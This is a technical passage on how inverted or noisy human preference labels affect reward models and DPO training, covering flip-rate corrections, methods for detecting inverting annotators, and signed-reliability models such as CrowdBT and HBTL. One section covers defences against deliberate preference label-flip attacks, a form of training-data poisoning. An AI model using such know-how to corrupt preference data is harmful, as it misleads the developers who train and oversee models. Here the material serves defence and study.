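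| Reliable annotators only | 0.88 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| The inverter only | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.88 |

(Calculations from the formula above.)

The pooled correction gives the right answer on average only if everyone has labelled the pair equally often. Otherwise, it gives impossible probabilities, such as 1.26 or −0.26. No finite gap corresponds to these values, so training keeps widening the gap until some other limit stops it, and on the inverter's pairs it widens the gap in the wrong direction. A network with shared parameters would average out some of these errors, but only where the inverter's pairs resemble everyone else's.

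The pooled correction doesn't recover the lost information, even when it is right on average. Dividing by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.5 here, doubles the random error in the observed share along with the signal. A developer would need about eight times as many labels to estimate the probability as precisely as with separate rates. Equal weighting requires the same increase, while dropping the inverter requires a far smaller one.

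### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

*When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, replaces the single flip rate with one for each comparison. Its method, FA-DPO, models the probability of the reported answer as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer without flipping and ε is the flip rate. A logistic regression predicts ε from the two responses' lengths, their implicit rewards, and how improbable their wording is under the language model. For each feature, it uses the average of the two responses' values and the size of the difference between them. Long or hard-to-read responses could therefore have a higher estimated flip rate.

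Unlike R3M, FA-DPO can reverse a label. A label's influence falls to zero at ε = 0.5 and changes sign above that, and at ε = 1 the method inverts the label exactly. In principle, it could therefore fully correct an inverter's labels.

FA-DPO doesn't use the annotator's identity. If the project assigns comparisons at random, the inverter's pairs look just like everyone else's, so the features can't predict which labels are inverted. The best estimate of ε is then about 0.25 for every comparison, far below the point at which the correction would reverse a label, and FA-DPO behaves much like a correction with one pooled rate.

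If the inverter labels one kind of material, such as all the long answers, an answer's features can identify who labeled it. The estimated flip rate for long answers might then rise above one half, and reversing those labels would be right as long as nobody else labels long answers. If a reliable annotator also labels some, noise correction would reverse that person's correct labels too.

FA-DPO also has to learn the flip rates from the data. It provably recovers the same policy as clean labels assuming the true flip rate of each comparison is known, but the proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes the reward or policy model is already correct. In practice, the method trains the language model first, uses its predictions to fit the flip rates, and then alternates between the two. Like RIME, it therefore depends on the early model being right about the comparisons in question.

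*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. The adjustment is meant for annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer properly, and the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) vary the rationality coefficient between comparisons. They ask a language model whether a cognitive bias is likely to have affected each judgment, and they reduce the coefficient when it is. This produced a more rational model even with strongly biased training data.

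Such a judge might rate an inverted answer to an easy question as biased and lower its weight. If the judge could also make the coefficient negative, the corrected label would come from the judge and the annotator's answer would contribute nothing, as happens when reversing every label that disagrees with the reward model.

### Defending against a limited number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) limits the harm that any set of up to K flipped labels could do, without trying to find which labels are wrong.

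The defence relies on the fact that, under the logistic loss, reversing a label changes the gradient with respect to the reward gap by exactly 1, whatever the predicted gap is. For the simple class of policies that the paper analyses, a flip's effect on training then depends only on the distance between the two responses' features. A developer can calculate this before training and without knowing which response won. Trim-K removes the K comparisons where a flip could have the largest effect, and a softer version reduces their weight.

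Trimming is a sensible precaution against an attacker who picks the most damaging comparisons, and the experiments show that it helps most in that situation. But an inverter doesn't choose which comparisons to corrupt. Suppose the inverter supplied 250 of 1,000 labels, assigned at random, and the developer sets K to 250. About a quarter of the comparisons that Trim-K removes, or some 62, will be the inverter's, which leaves about 188 inverted labels among the remaining 750, still a 25% share.

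The guarantee still applies here because it covers every set of up to K flips, but it becomes weak. One part of the error bound accounts for the loss of good comparisons and grows in proportion to the share removed. The removed comparisons have the largest differences in features and may also be among the most informative.

### The best non-negative weight is zero

Methods that weight each annotator use annotator identities. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for every annotator in MultiPref, a large collection of human preferences that records who gave each label. It rated most annotators as highly reliable and down-weighted the labels of a considerable number of others. The resulting language models did better than models trained with ordinary DPO.

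Down-weighting suits a careless annotator, whose labels still contain some correct information, but the best non-negative weight for an inverter is zero. If a reward model is already exactly right and the true reward gap between two responses is 2, a reliable annotator's labels push the model's estimate of the gap up with a force of 0.12 in 88% of cases and down with a force of 0.88 in the other 12%, so the pushes cancel out. For an inverter, the percentages are swapped, and the average push is −0.76. A positive weight makes this push smaller but can't change its direction, so the model moves away from the truth.

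Down-weighting inverters can at best match discarding them. For the crowd with one inverter in four, the learned gap is 0.80 when the inverter has full weight, 1.22 at half weight and 1.78 at a tenth, and it reaches the true value of 2 only at zero. With very few labels, a small positive weight might happen to restrain an overconfident fit, but adding random errors to the labels would do that equally well.

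A developer also can't fix this by giving the inverter's loss a negative weight. With a weight of 1 for each of the three reliable annotators and −1 for the inverter, the loss gradients cancel only at a predicted probability of 1.26. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the learned reward gap grows without limit. The sign has to multiply the reward gap inside the logistic function, as it does in signed models. This has the same effect as reversing the label.

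A method can also learn its weights from validation data. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) starts with weights based on the model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to maximise performance on the validation data. If the validation labels are trustworthy, they provide the independent evidence that a loss filter lacks, and the inverter's weights should fall towards zero. But if the same crowd labelled the validation data, it contains the same inverted labels as the training data.

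### When discarding is good enough

Discarding an inverter is often reasonable. The standard error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so losing a quarter of them multiplies it by 1/√0.75, an increase of about 15%. Losing a tenth would increase it by 5%, and losing two fifths by 29%. The smaller losses would make little difference to a project with many labels, and discarding avoids the risk of inverting an annotator's labels by mistake.

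This calculation assumes that the remaining annotators have judged the same kinds of behaviour as the inverter. If they haven't, discarding the inverter's labels leaves a gap that more labels on other behaviour won't fill. In the earlier example of speed and smoothness, dropping the inverter leaves the reward model with no evidence about smoothness, so it might give smoothness a weight of zero. The faster and smoother clip would then score 2 higher than the other clip. That is better than the −2 under equal weighting, but flipping the inverter's labels would recover the full difference of 6.

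## How to detect an inverting annotator, and how often one turns up

The quickest way to find an inverting annotator is to ask questions with known answers. Without such questions, a developer can compare annotators who judged the same pairs. If no pairs overlap, the developer can compare each annotator's labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone else's labels.

### Questions with known answers

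An anchor comparison has a right answer that the developer knows without asking the annotators. An arithmetic project could pair a correct solution with a wrong one, and a walking-robot project could pair a robot that walks with one that has fallen over. Shejole and colleagues say that many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on questions with known answers by default, but that suitable questions are often unavailable and can be costly to ask.

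A pass mark is enough for removing bad workers, but a developer looking for inverters needs the score itself. A worker who gets 5 of 10 anchors wrong is probably guessing, while one who gets all 10 wrong almost certainly isn't. A random annotator gets each anchor wrong with probability one half, so the chance of at least k wrong answers out of n is

P(at least k wrong) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

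where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. For 9 of 10, this comes to 11/1,024, or about 1%. For 18 of 20, it is 211/1,048,576, or about 0.02%. Among 500 random annotators, the shorter test therefore raises about five false alarms and the longer one 0.1 on average.

The developer could ask everyone ten questions, then ask ten more only of those who get at least nine wrong. For 500 annotators who answer at random, this takes about 5,050 answers, compared with 10,000 if everyone answers 20 questions. If the developer also requires at least nine wrong answers in the second round, the expected number of false alarms is 0.06.

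The anchors should be easy, because inverters err most on clear cases. At a reward gap of 4, an annotator with β = −1 is wrong 98% of the time and gets at least 18 of 20 anchors wrong in 99% of tests. At a gap of 2, the same annotator gets at least 18 wrong in only 57% of tests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest using responses that are obviously wrong, off-topic or exceptional, on which any attentive annotator should agree. The anchors should also cover every criterion and kind of material in the project, since an annotator may read the helpfulness scale correctly but the harmfulness scale backwards.

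### Agreement on shared pairs

Annotators who have judged the same pairs can serve as a check on each other. Suppose one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) − P(disagree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs and disagree on 18%, a difference of 0.64. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, they agree on 18% of pairs, and the difference is −0.64. A random annotator agrees with anyone on half the pairs.

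Two inverters also agree with each other on 82% of pairs, because their two negative factors multiply to a positive one. Agreement rates therefore split annotators into two opposing groups, but identifying the correct group requires an anchor or an assumption about the majority.

With three annotators, the developer can also estimate how accurate each one is. Let s₁₂ be the observed difference between agreement and disagreement for annotators 1 and 2, and define s₁₃ and s₂₃ in the same way. Then

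(2p₁ − 1)² = s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃

If s₁₂ is 0.64 and the other two are −0.64, the right-hand side is 0.64, so annotator 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Once we know which is correct for one annotator, we can work out how often the other two are right.

Two annotators often share very few pairs. For a data set on national populations, Jin and colleagues asked 199 workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, which of two countries had more people. Each worker received 16 pairs drawn at random from 105, so any two workers shared about 2.4 on average. But each pair had about 30 answers, so we can compare each worker with the majority of the others. The majority should exclude the worker's own answer, which would otherwise raise the agreement.

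Clear pairs are again the most informative. A reliable annotator with β = 1 and an inverter with β = −1 agree on 49.5% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but on only 9% of pairs with a gap of 3.

The formula fails if annotators make the same mistakes for the same reason. Two people who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, regardless of which answer is better. If most annotators do this, one who judges quality correctly could look like an inverter wherever the longer answer is worse.

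### When no pairs overlap

If only one annotator labels each comparison, the developer can train a reward model on everyone else's labels and count how often its predictions match the annotator's answers. The same formula applies, with q now standing for the model's accuracy on those pairs.

The training data must leave out the annotator being tested, because a network trained on a person's inverted labels may reproduce them. Training a separate model for each of 500 annotators would take a lot of compute, but the developer can divide them into ten groups and train ten models, each without one group. Other inverters will remain in the training data, but as long as they are a minority and their work overlaps with other people's, they mostly shrink the predicted gaps without reversing them.

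The number of labels needed depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose an annotator is right 10% of the time. If the model is right on 80% of pairs, the two agree on 26% of pairs, and by the three-standard-error rule about 30 labels are enough to distinguish the annotator from someone who is guessing. If the model is right on only 60% of pairs, agreement rises to 42% and the developer needs about 340 labels.

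It also helps to sort the annotator's labels by the size of the predicted gap. Agreement is near 50% for any annotator where the model predicts little difference. As the gap grows, agreement rises towards 100% for a reliable annotator, falls towards zero for an inverter, and stays near 50% for a random annotator.

This check is least reliable for specialists. If only one person labels medical questions, the model has learned nothing about medicine from anyone else and may rely on a cue, such as a confident tone, that favors the worse answers there. A good medical annotator would then disagree with the model most of the time. A few medical anchors would show whether the annotator or the model is wrong.

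### Patterns that resemble inversion

Asking an annotator the same question twice can distinguish an inverter from someone who is guessing, but not from a reliable annotator. If an annotator is right with probability p and their two answers are independent, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is (2p − 1)². Someone who is right 10% of the time therefore repeats their choice as often as someone who is right 90% of the time. People who remember their first answer will be more consistent than the formula predicts.

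The table shows how several kinds of annotator would do on each check if the developer randomises which item appears on the left. The figures are calculations that assume reliable annotators are right 90% of the time and inverters 10%.

| Annotator | Anchors right | Same choice when a pair is repeated | Same choice when the sides are swapped | Agreement with a reliable annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
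| Reliable | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Inverting | 10% | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reliable, but half the data files have swapped columns | 50% | 82% within a file, 18% between a swapped and an unswapped file | 82% within a file, 18% between a swapped and an unswapped file | 50% |

An annotator who always picks the left looks random on anchors but is easy to recognise when a pair comes back with its sides swapped. Randomising the sides is essential. If the right answer to every anchor were on the right, this person would get them all wrong and look like a perfect inverter. Some models handle such habits directly. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a 2019 method that treats each answer as a mixture:

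P(A preferred to B) = w × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − w) × σ(b · x)

Here w is the worker's skill, x lists irrelevant features of the task such as screen position, and b measures how strongly the worker responds to them. Since w lies between 0 and 1, FactorBT can discount a worker's judgment but not reverse it.

A swapped column can produce the same labels as a misread scale, so the developer has to compare annotators to tell the two apart. A software fault should show up in the labels of everyone who used the same version of the page, probably starting on the same day. If the fault affects only some files, a good annotator can look random overall while being right 90% of the time in one file and 10% in another. The developer should compute each annotator's scores by file and by date before deciding that anyone is guessing.

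Repeated questions are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to measure consistency. In their example, 500 repeated judgments at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### How common inversion is in crowdsourced rankings

There is much more evidence that annotators are unreliable than that they invert their preferences. As evidence that label quality varies, Shejole and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues on malicious behaviour in online surveys. But the share of malicious workers would not be the share who invert, because someone who clicks through a task to get paid mostly answers at random. Estimates for language-model data have the same problem. RE-PO gives low reliability scores to a considerable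 number of MultiPref annotators, but those scores could equally reflect guessing.

Two crowdsourced data sets would allow a more direct count of inverting annotators, since both record who gave each answer and what the correct answer was. One is the FaceAge set of age judgments. The other comes from Xi Chen and colleagues, who in 2013 had 624 workers compare the difficulty of passages whose reading levels were known. Shejole and colleagues estimated every worker's reliability in both data sets, allowing negative values, but published only the accuracy of the resulting rankings, not how many workers had negative estimates.

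Counting the workers who were wrong more than half the time would overstate inversion. The passage data have about 19 comparisons per worker. With that many each, even if every worker were right 65% of the time, about 9% of them, or some 55 people, would score below half by chance. With FaceAge's average of 61 comparisons per worker, under 1% would.

The published rankings give indirect evidence of how common inverters are. If many workers inverted, methods that can reverse their labels should do noticeably better than methods that can't. Four of the methods that Shejole and colleagues compared can reverse labels. CrowdBT, from Chen and colleagues' 2013 paper, gives each worker a probability of being correct, which can fall below one half. BoRaEM, Shejole and colleagues' own method, gives each worker a reliability score that can be negative, as do HBTL and HTCV, two models from Jin and colleagues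 that assume different kinds of random error. The table gives the share of pairs that each of these four methods, and two that can't reverse labels, ordered correctly on the original data, with no simulated bad workers added.

| Method | Can it reverse a worker's labels? | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | No | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | No | 79.16% | 69.47% |
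| CrowdBT | Yes | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HTCV | Yes | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| HBTL | Yes | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | Yes | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, the best method gains only 0.20 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry. We can infer little about unscreened crowds from this, because FaceAge's creators screened annotators with easy test questions, the kind an inverter is most likely to get wrong. The gain is also a poor measure of how many inverters remain, since plain Bradley–Terry still works well with a minority of them when labels are plentiful.

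On the reading passages, for which Shejole and colleagues found no record of screening, the largest gain is 1.98 points. FactorBT gains 1.43 of those points without reversing anyone's labels. BoRaEM, the best of the three signed models, scores only 0.12 points higher than FactorBT, and HTCV scores slightly lower. Most of the improvement could therefore come from discounting workers who guess or favour one side of the screen. A few inverters could explain the rest, but so could ordinary differences between the methods, and the published accuracies have no margins of error.

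Jin and colleagues also found modest gains when they fitted HBTL to real data. They measured ranking quality by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On the reading passages, tau rose from 0.347 with plain Bradley–Terry to 0.376 with HBTL. On the country data, it rose from 0.752 to 0.790, which means HBTL ordered 94 of the 105 pairs correctly and plain Bradley–Terry ordered 92. These are each method's best results from four settings of regularisation, a penalty that limits overfitting. At the two stronger settings, HBTL did no better than plain Bradley–Terry on the country data.

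### Inconsistent ratings of harmful prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings are closer to the judgments that language-model developers collect, although the annotators rated prompts one at a time instead of choosing between two.

In one analysis, a researcher identified four pairs of prompts on the same subject and judged which in each pair was more harmful. In 31 of the 392 pairs of ratings (7.9%), the annotator scored the prompt judged less harmful more than 15 points higher than the other. For example, one annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

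Someone who had reversed the scale should tend to rate all four pairs in the wrong order. On the pair about child grooming, only three of 99 annotators reversed the order by more than 15 points, so at most three could have reversed all four pairs by that margin. More than three may still have reversed the scale, because the average ratings of the two prompts in that pair were only 6 points apart. Many people who had reversed the scale would therefore have rated them no more than 15 points apart.

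Comparing prompts on different subjects would be a better test. Annotators gave two prompts about Goldman Sachs an average rating of 6, and the two about child grooming average ratings of 80 and 86. Anyone who had reversed the scale would rate the Goldman Sachs prompts far higher than the grooming prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many annotators reversed the scale.

They do show that less consistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. They grouped the prompts by subject, measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a subject, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates similar prompts alike. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating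 was −0.65.

Inconsistent annotators can change the verdict on a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. In their headline result, removing the inconsistent annotators changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix instead reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

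Lenient rating isn't inversion. An annotator who rates every prompt 13 points too low still puts the prompts in the right order, and pairwise comparisons record only the order. The consistency ratio can't detect inversion either, because replacing every rating r with 100 − r leaves all the variances unchanged. A careful annotator who had reversed the scale would still count as one of the most consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found a continuous spread of ratios with no separate cluster of bad annotators, which is evidence against a distinct group of careless people. But their data could easily include a few consistent inverters.

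The true share of inverters is unknown and may be very low, so a developer should allow for that. Suppose a crowd of 1,000 includes 100 random annotators and a single inverter. Ten easy anchors would flag, on average, one random annotator along with the inverter, so a flagged person would be about equally likely to be either. With 20 anchors and a threshold of 18, the test would flag an average of 0.02 random annotators, so a flagged person would very likely be the inverter.

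## Fitting a reliability with a sign for each annotator

A developer who has found an inverter can reverse that person's labels and train as usual. But this treats everyone as either fully reliable or fully inverted, and many annotators fall somewhere in between. The developer can instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the same comparisons used to estimate the rewards, which requires one extra number per annotator. Researchers have used either the probability that the annotator is correct or a signed reliability for this number.

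### The correctness channel

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers reports the wrong category when nobody knows the true one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended this line of work to comparisons. Their method, CrowdBT, assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, then reports it with probability q and reverses it otherwise:

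P(annotator reports A over B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is the correction for a flip rate of ε = 1 − q, except that the fit estimates a separate rate for each annotator. At q = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the rewards are, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the estimated rewards. At q = 0 every label counts as its reverse.

CrowdBT finds the scores and correctness probabilities that make the recorded answers most likely. It also adds an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real item. Without this item, the fit may have no finite solution. For example, if one group of items won every comparison with the rest, raising that group's scores would always improve the fit.

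CrowdBT can also choose which annotator should label which pair next. It spends some of the budget on pairs whose order is already fairly certain, to test the annotators, and the rest on uncertain pairs, to improve the ranking. Chen and colleagues report that, on real data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost.

### The signed model

GLAD, the image-labelling model by Whitehill and colleagues, gives the probability of a correct label as σ(a × b), where a is the labeller's expertise, which can be negative, and b is a positive number that is larger for easier images.

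Jin and colleagues use a signed coefficient for rankings. In their model, an annotator perceives each item's score with some random error, then picks the item that seems better. The model divides each annotator's error by a number β, so annotators with a larger β are more accurate. One version, HBTL, assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two errors then follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of reporting A over B is σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))). Another version, HTCV, assumes normally distributed errors.

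A negative β can't describe an amount of random error, so Jin and colleagues justify it by assuming that an adversarial annotator sees an item's score r as C − r, where C is a constant. When the annotator compares two items, the constant cancels and the reward gap changes sign, which is equivalent to making β negative.

A continuous coefficient can move gradually from positive to negative, which avoids deciding separately whether to reverse each of 624 workers, a choice among 2⁶²⁴ combinations. Models that describe annotator quality only by the size of the random error can't represent inversion this way. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier ranking model by Maksims Volkovs and Richard Zemel, which represents quality as a variance and so can't distinguish an inverter from someone who is guessing.

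### Where the two models disagree

The channel and the signed model are identical for a fully reliable annotator (q = 1, β = 1), a random one (q = 0.5, β = 0) and a full inverter (q = 0, β = −1), but differ for annotators in between. They still give almost the same predictions on nearly equal items if β = 2q − 1, so a correctness probability of 0.9 corresponds to a signed reliability of 0.8. The table shows each model's predicted probability that such an annotator, and the matching inverter, will choose the better item.

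| Reward gap | Channel, q = 0.9 | Signed, β = 0.8 | Channel, q = 0.1 | Signed, β = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 54% | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 68% | 69% | 32% | 31% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 89% | 96% | 11% | 4% |
| 8 | 90% | 99.8% | 10% | 0.2% |

(Calculations from the two formulas.)

In the channel, an annotator with q = 0.9 never has more than a 90% chance of choosing the better response, however obvious the answer is, and an inverter with q = 0.1 never has less than a 10% chance. In the signed model, this probability approaches 100% or 0% as the gap between the responses grows, unless β is zero.

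The signed model is therefore sensitive to slips on easy comparisons. Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs, each with a gap of 8, and misclicks once. With the rewards held fixed, the best-fitting β is 0.57, because σ(0.57 × 8) is 0.99. The model then predicts that the annotator will be right only 64% of the time at a gap of 1, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts 73%. The channel instead estimates q at 0.99 and still predicts 73%. Similarly, if an inverter forgets to invert one of the 100 pairs, the signed model's best-fitting β is −0.57.

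The channel makes the opposite mistake with an annotator who never misclicks but has trouble seeing small differences in quality. If the annotator's true β is 0.5, they are right 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 98% of the time at a gap of 8. A channel fitted to labels at a gap of 1 would set q to 0.77 and predict that they are right only 76% of the time at a gap of 8.

Anchor comparisons can show which description fits better. The channel fits better if an annotator's error rate levels off at, say, 10% even on the clearest pairs, and the signed model fits better if the rate keeps falling towards zero. For an inverter, the developer would look at the rate of correct answers instead. Many projects also ask annotators to rank more than two responses at once. Jin and colleagues point out that their model, unlike CrowdBT, extends naturally to such rankings because it describes how annotators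 perceive individual items.

### Updating a correctness probability

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. In the channel, the hidden variable is whether the annotator reversed a given answer. EM alternates between estimating the probability that each answer was reversed and using those probabilities to update the model.

If p is the probability that the current reward model gives to the reported answer, the chance that the annotator reported it without reversing is

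h = q × p / (q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p))

The annotator's new correctness probability is the average of h over all their labels. Suppose the model is 90% sure of its prediction on every pair, and an annotator contradicts it every time, so p is always 0.1. Starting from q = 0.5, the first update gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10, and the second gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012. Each round divides the odds of a faithful report by nine, so the estimate keeps falling towards zero. The table gives the same calculation for three other annotators.

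| Labels that contradict the model | Start | After one update | After two updates | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 |

(Calculations for a fixed reward model that is 90% sure on every pair.)

How fast q changes depends on how confident the model is. If the model gave its preferred answer only 60% probability, q for the annotator who always contradicts it would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.31. On a pair where the model gives both answers equal probability, h equals q, so the label provides no evidence about the annotator.

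EM also updates the rewards, counting each label as reported with weight h and as reversed with weight 1 − h. The resulting gradient on the reward gap, measured in favour of the reported winner, is h − p. This equals the usual 1 − p for a faithful annotator (h = 1), −p for a full inverter (h = 0), as with a reversed label, and zero for a random annotator (h = p).

By the same formula, if an annotator with q = 0.9 contradicts a predicted gap of 8, the force in the channel model is only about 0.003, compared with nearly 1 in a signed model with β = 1. This protects the rewards from misclicks, but a correct label also has little effect where the model is confidently wrong.

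EM can't start at q = 1, because h would then be 1 for every label and q would never change. Chen and colleagues recommend starting every annotator at 1, but they update the correctness probabilities with a version of Newton's method, which can move away from 1. They fit the scores first, then alternate between updating the probabilities and the scores. For a crowd with many bad annotators, they recommend starting from each person's share of correct answers on a few questions with known answers. If no known answers are available, they suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged and on which at least 90% agree.

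### Updating a signed reliability

The signed model has no hidden variable, so gradient descent can fit it directly. If y is 1 when the annotator reports A and 0 when they report B, and the gap is r(A) − r(B), each label changes the annotator's reliability by

change in β = step size × (y − σ(β × gap)) × gap

The term in brackets is the error in the prediction. When A is the better item, the term is positive and β rises if the annotator reports A, and β falls if the annotator reports B. The table shows the average result of one update for three annotators who start at β = 0.5, with a gap of 2 and a step size of 0.1.

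| Annotator | Chooses the better item | Predicted | Average change | New β | Where β settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | 73% | +0.03 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Random | 50% | 73% | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Inverting | 12% | 73% | −0.12 | 0.38 | −1 |

(Calculations with the rewards held fixed.)

The inverter's reliability crosses zero on the fifth update and continues to −1. The same formula applies on both sides of zero, so no separate rule is needed to decide when to reverse the labels. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a random annotator's average update is zero at β = 0 and points back towards zero from any other value. Their proof covers only the average update with the rewards held fixed. In training, small batches of labels can make β overshoot, and the rewards change at the same time.

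Clear comparisons again provide most of the evidence. At β = 0, the average update for a reliable or inverting annotator is about 76 times as large at a gap of 2 as at a gap of 0.2. This is partly because the annotator answers clear pairs more consistently and partly because the formula multiplies the error by the gap.

The rewards have a similar update. Each label changes the gap in favour of A in proportion to β × (y − σ(β × gap)). At β = −1 and a gap of 2, a report that B is better (y = 0) gives −1 × (0 − 0.12), or +0.12, so it slightly widens the gap in favour of A. As an inverter's reliability falls from positive to negative, the influence of their labels on the rewards shrinks, reaches zero when the reliability is zero, and then reverses direction.

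Jin and colleagues take one gradient step on the scores and one on the reliabilities in each round, starting with equal scores and every reliability at 1. The loss has a single minimum when either the scores or the reliabilities are fixed, but not when both vary. They prove that the method converges quickly if it starts close enough to the true values. For HBTL, the distance between the starting and true reliabilities must be within half the size of the smallest true reliability. An inverter with a true reliability of −1 is a distance of 2 from the starting value of 1, so the proof doesn't cover the default start when the crowd includes inverters. The evidence that the method works in that case comes from simulations.

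### Rankings when a third of the annotators invert

In these simulations, nine annotators compare 20 items with scores between 0 and 1. The annotators are split into a group of three and a group of six. The larger group is less accurate, except in some settings where the two are equally accurate. In the adversarial condition, Jin and colleagues invert the preferences of one annotator in the smaller group and two in the larger, a third of the total. Each annotator labels between 20% and 80% of 380 comparisons, which include every pair twice.

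The table compares Kendall's tau with and without the inverters, averaged over 100 runs. The reliabilities are absolute values, with the accurate group's first.

| Share labelled | Reliabilities of the groups | Plain Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | HBTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.933 → 0.725 | 0.931 → 0.931 | 0.931 → 0.931 |
| 80% | 10 and 0.25 | 0.879 → 0.614 | 0.962 → 0.967 | 0.964 → 0.966 |
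| 20% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.820 → 0.498 | 0.803 → 0.803 | 0.807 → 0.807 |
| 20% | 5 and 0.25 | 0.663 → 0.305 | 0.798 → 0.712 | 0.805 → 0.709 |

(Without inverters → with inverters.)

In the first three rows, inverting a third of the annotators does no measurable harm to either method that can reverse labels, as information theory predicts. In the first row, the share of pairs that plain Bradley–Terry orders correctly falls from about 97% to 86%.

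In the last row, the six less accurate annotators choose the better item at most 56% of the time, and each supplies only about 76 labels. HBTL's average tau falls from 0.805 to 0.709, and its standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.38. If 94 of the 100 runs had a tau of about 0.805 and the other six produced the same ranking in reverse, the average would be 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.38. The failures therefore look like a few complete reversals rather than a general loss of accuracy.

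HBTL has little advantage over CrowdBT, even though Jin and colleagues generated the data from HBTL's formula. For ranking a fixed list of items, being able to reverse an annotator's labels seems to matter much more than which of the two formulas is used.

### Fitting the signed model with a neural network

An unstable fit does more damage when a policy trains on the learned rewards. Hosseini and colleagues review earlier methods that combine neural reward models with annotator reliability. Deep Crowd-BT, from 2022, estimates the reliability of each comparison partly from other people's labels for the same pair. A 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and colleagues multiplies the reward gap by each annotator's expertise, but doesn't allow negative expertise.

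Their own method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each annotator a signed reliability and works when no two annotators label the same pair. They first released it in January 2026 and later revised it. It changes only how PEBBLE learns the reward and leaves policy training as it was. Every annotator starts with a raw reliability of 0.01, and the reward network's last layer starts at zero, so it initially gives all behaviour the same reward. Each training step then has five parts:

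1. Draw a batch of labels from all annotators and compute the reward gap for each pair.
2. Apply the tanh function to each raw reliability, which limits it to between −1 and 1, and divide the results by the largest absolute value among them.
3. Calculate a confidence weight for each annotator, which is the absolute value of their bounded reliability divided by the crowd's average absolute value.
4. Update the reward network using the weighted loss, treating the reliabilities and weights as constants.
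5. Update the reliabilities using the unweighted loss, treating the reward gaps as constants.

The last two updates take place together. An optional cap limits how far any reliability can move in one step.

Part 2 deals with the scale of the reliabilities. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability leaves all predictions unchanged, so the labels can't determine the scale. But the scale affects training, because a label's effect on the reward is proportional to the annotator's reliability. With the raw starting value of 0.01, the reward network would hardly learn. Later, a consistent annotator's reliability could grow without limit, and a few surprising labels from that person could dominate an update. After the division, every reliability starts at exactly 1, so the first update of the reward is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. From then on, the largest absolute value among the reliabilities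 stays at 1.

The tanh function keeps the influence of good annotators similar. It maps raw reliabilities of 2 and 3 to 0.96 and 0.995, so a small difference in consistency, or in how long the raw value has been growing, doesn't give one annotator much more influence than another.

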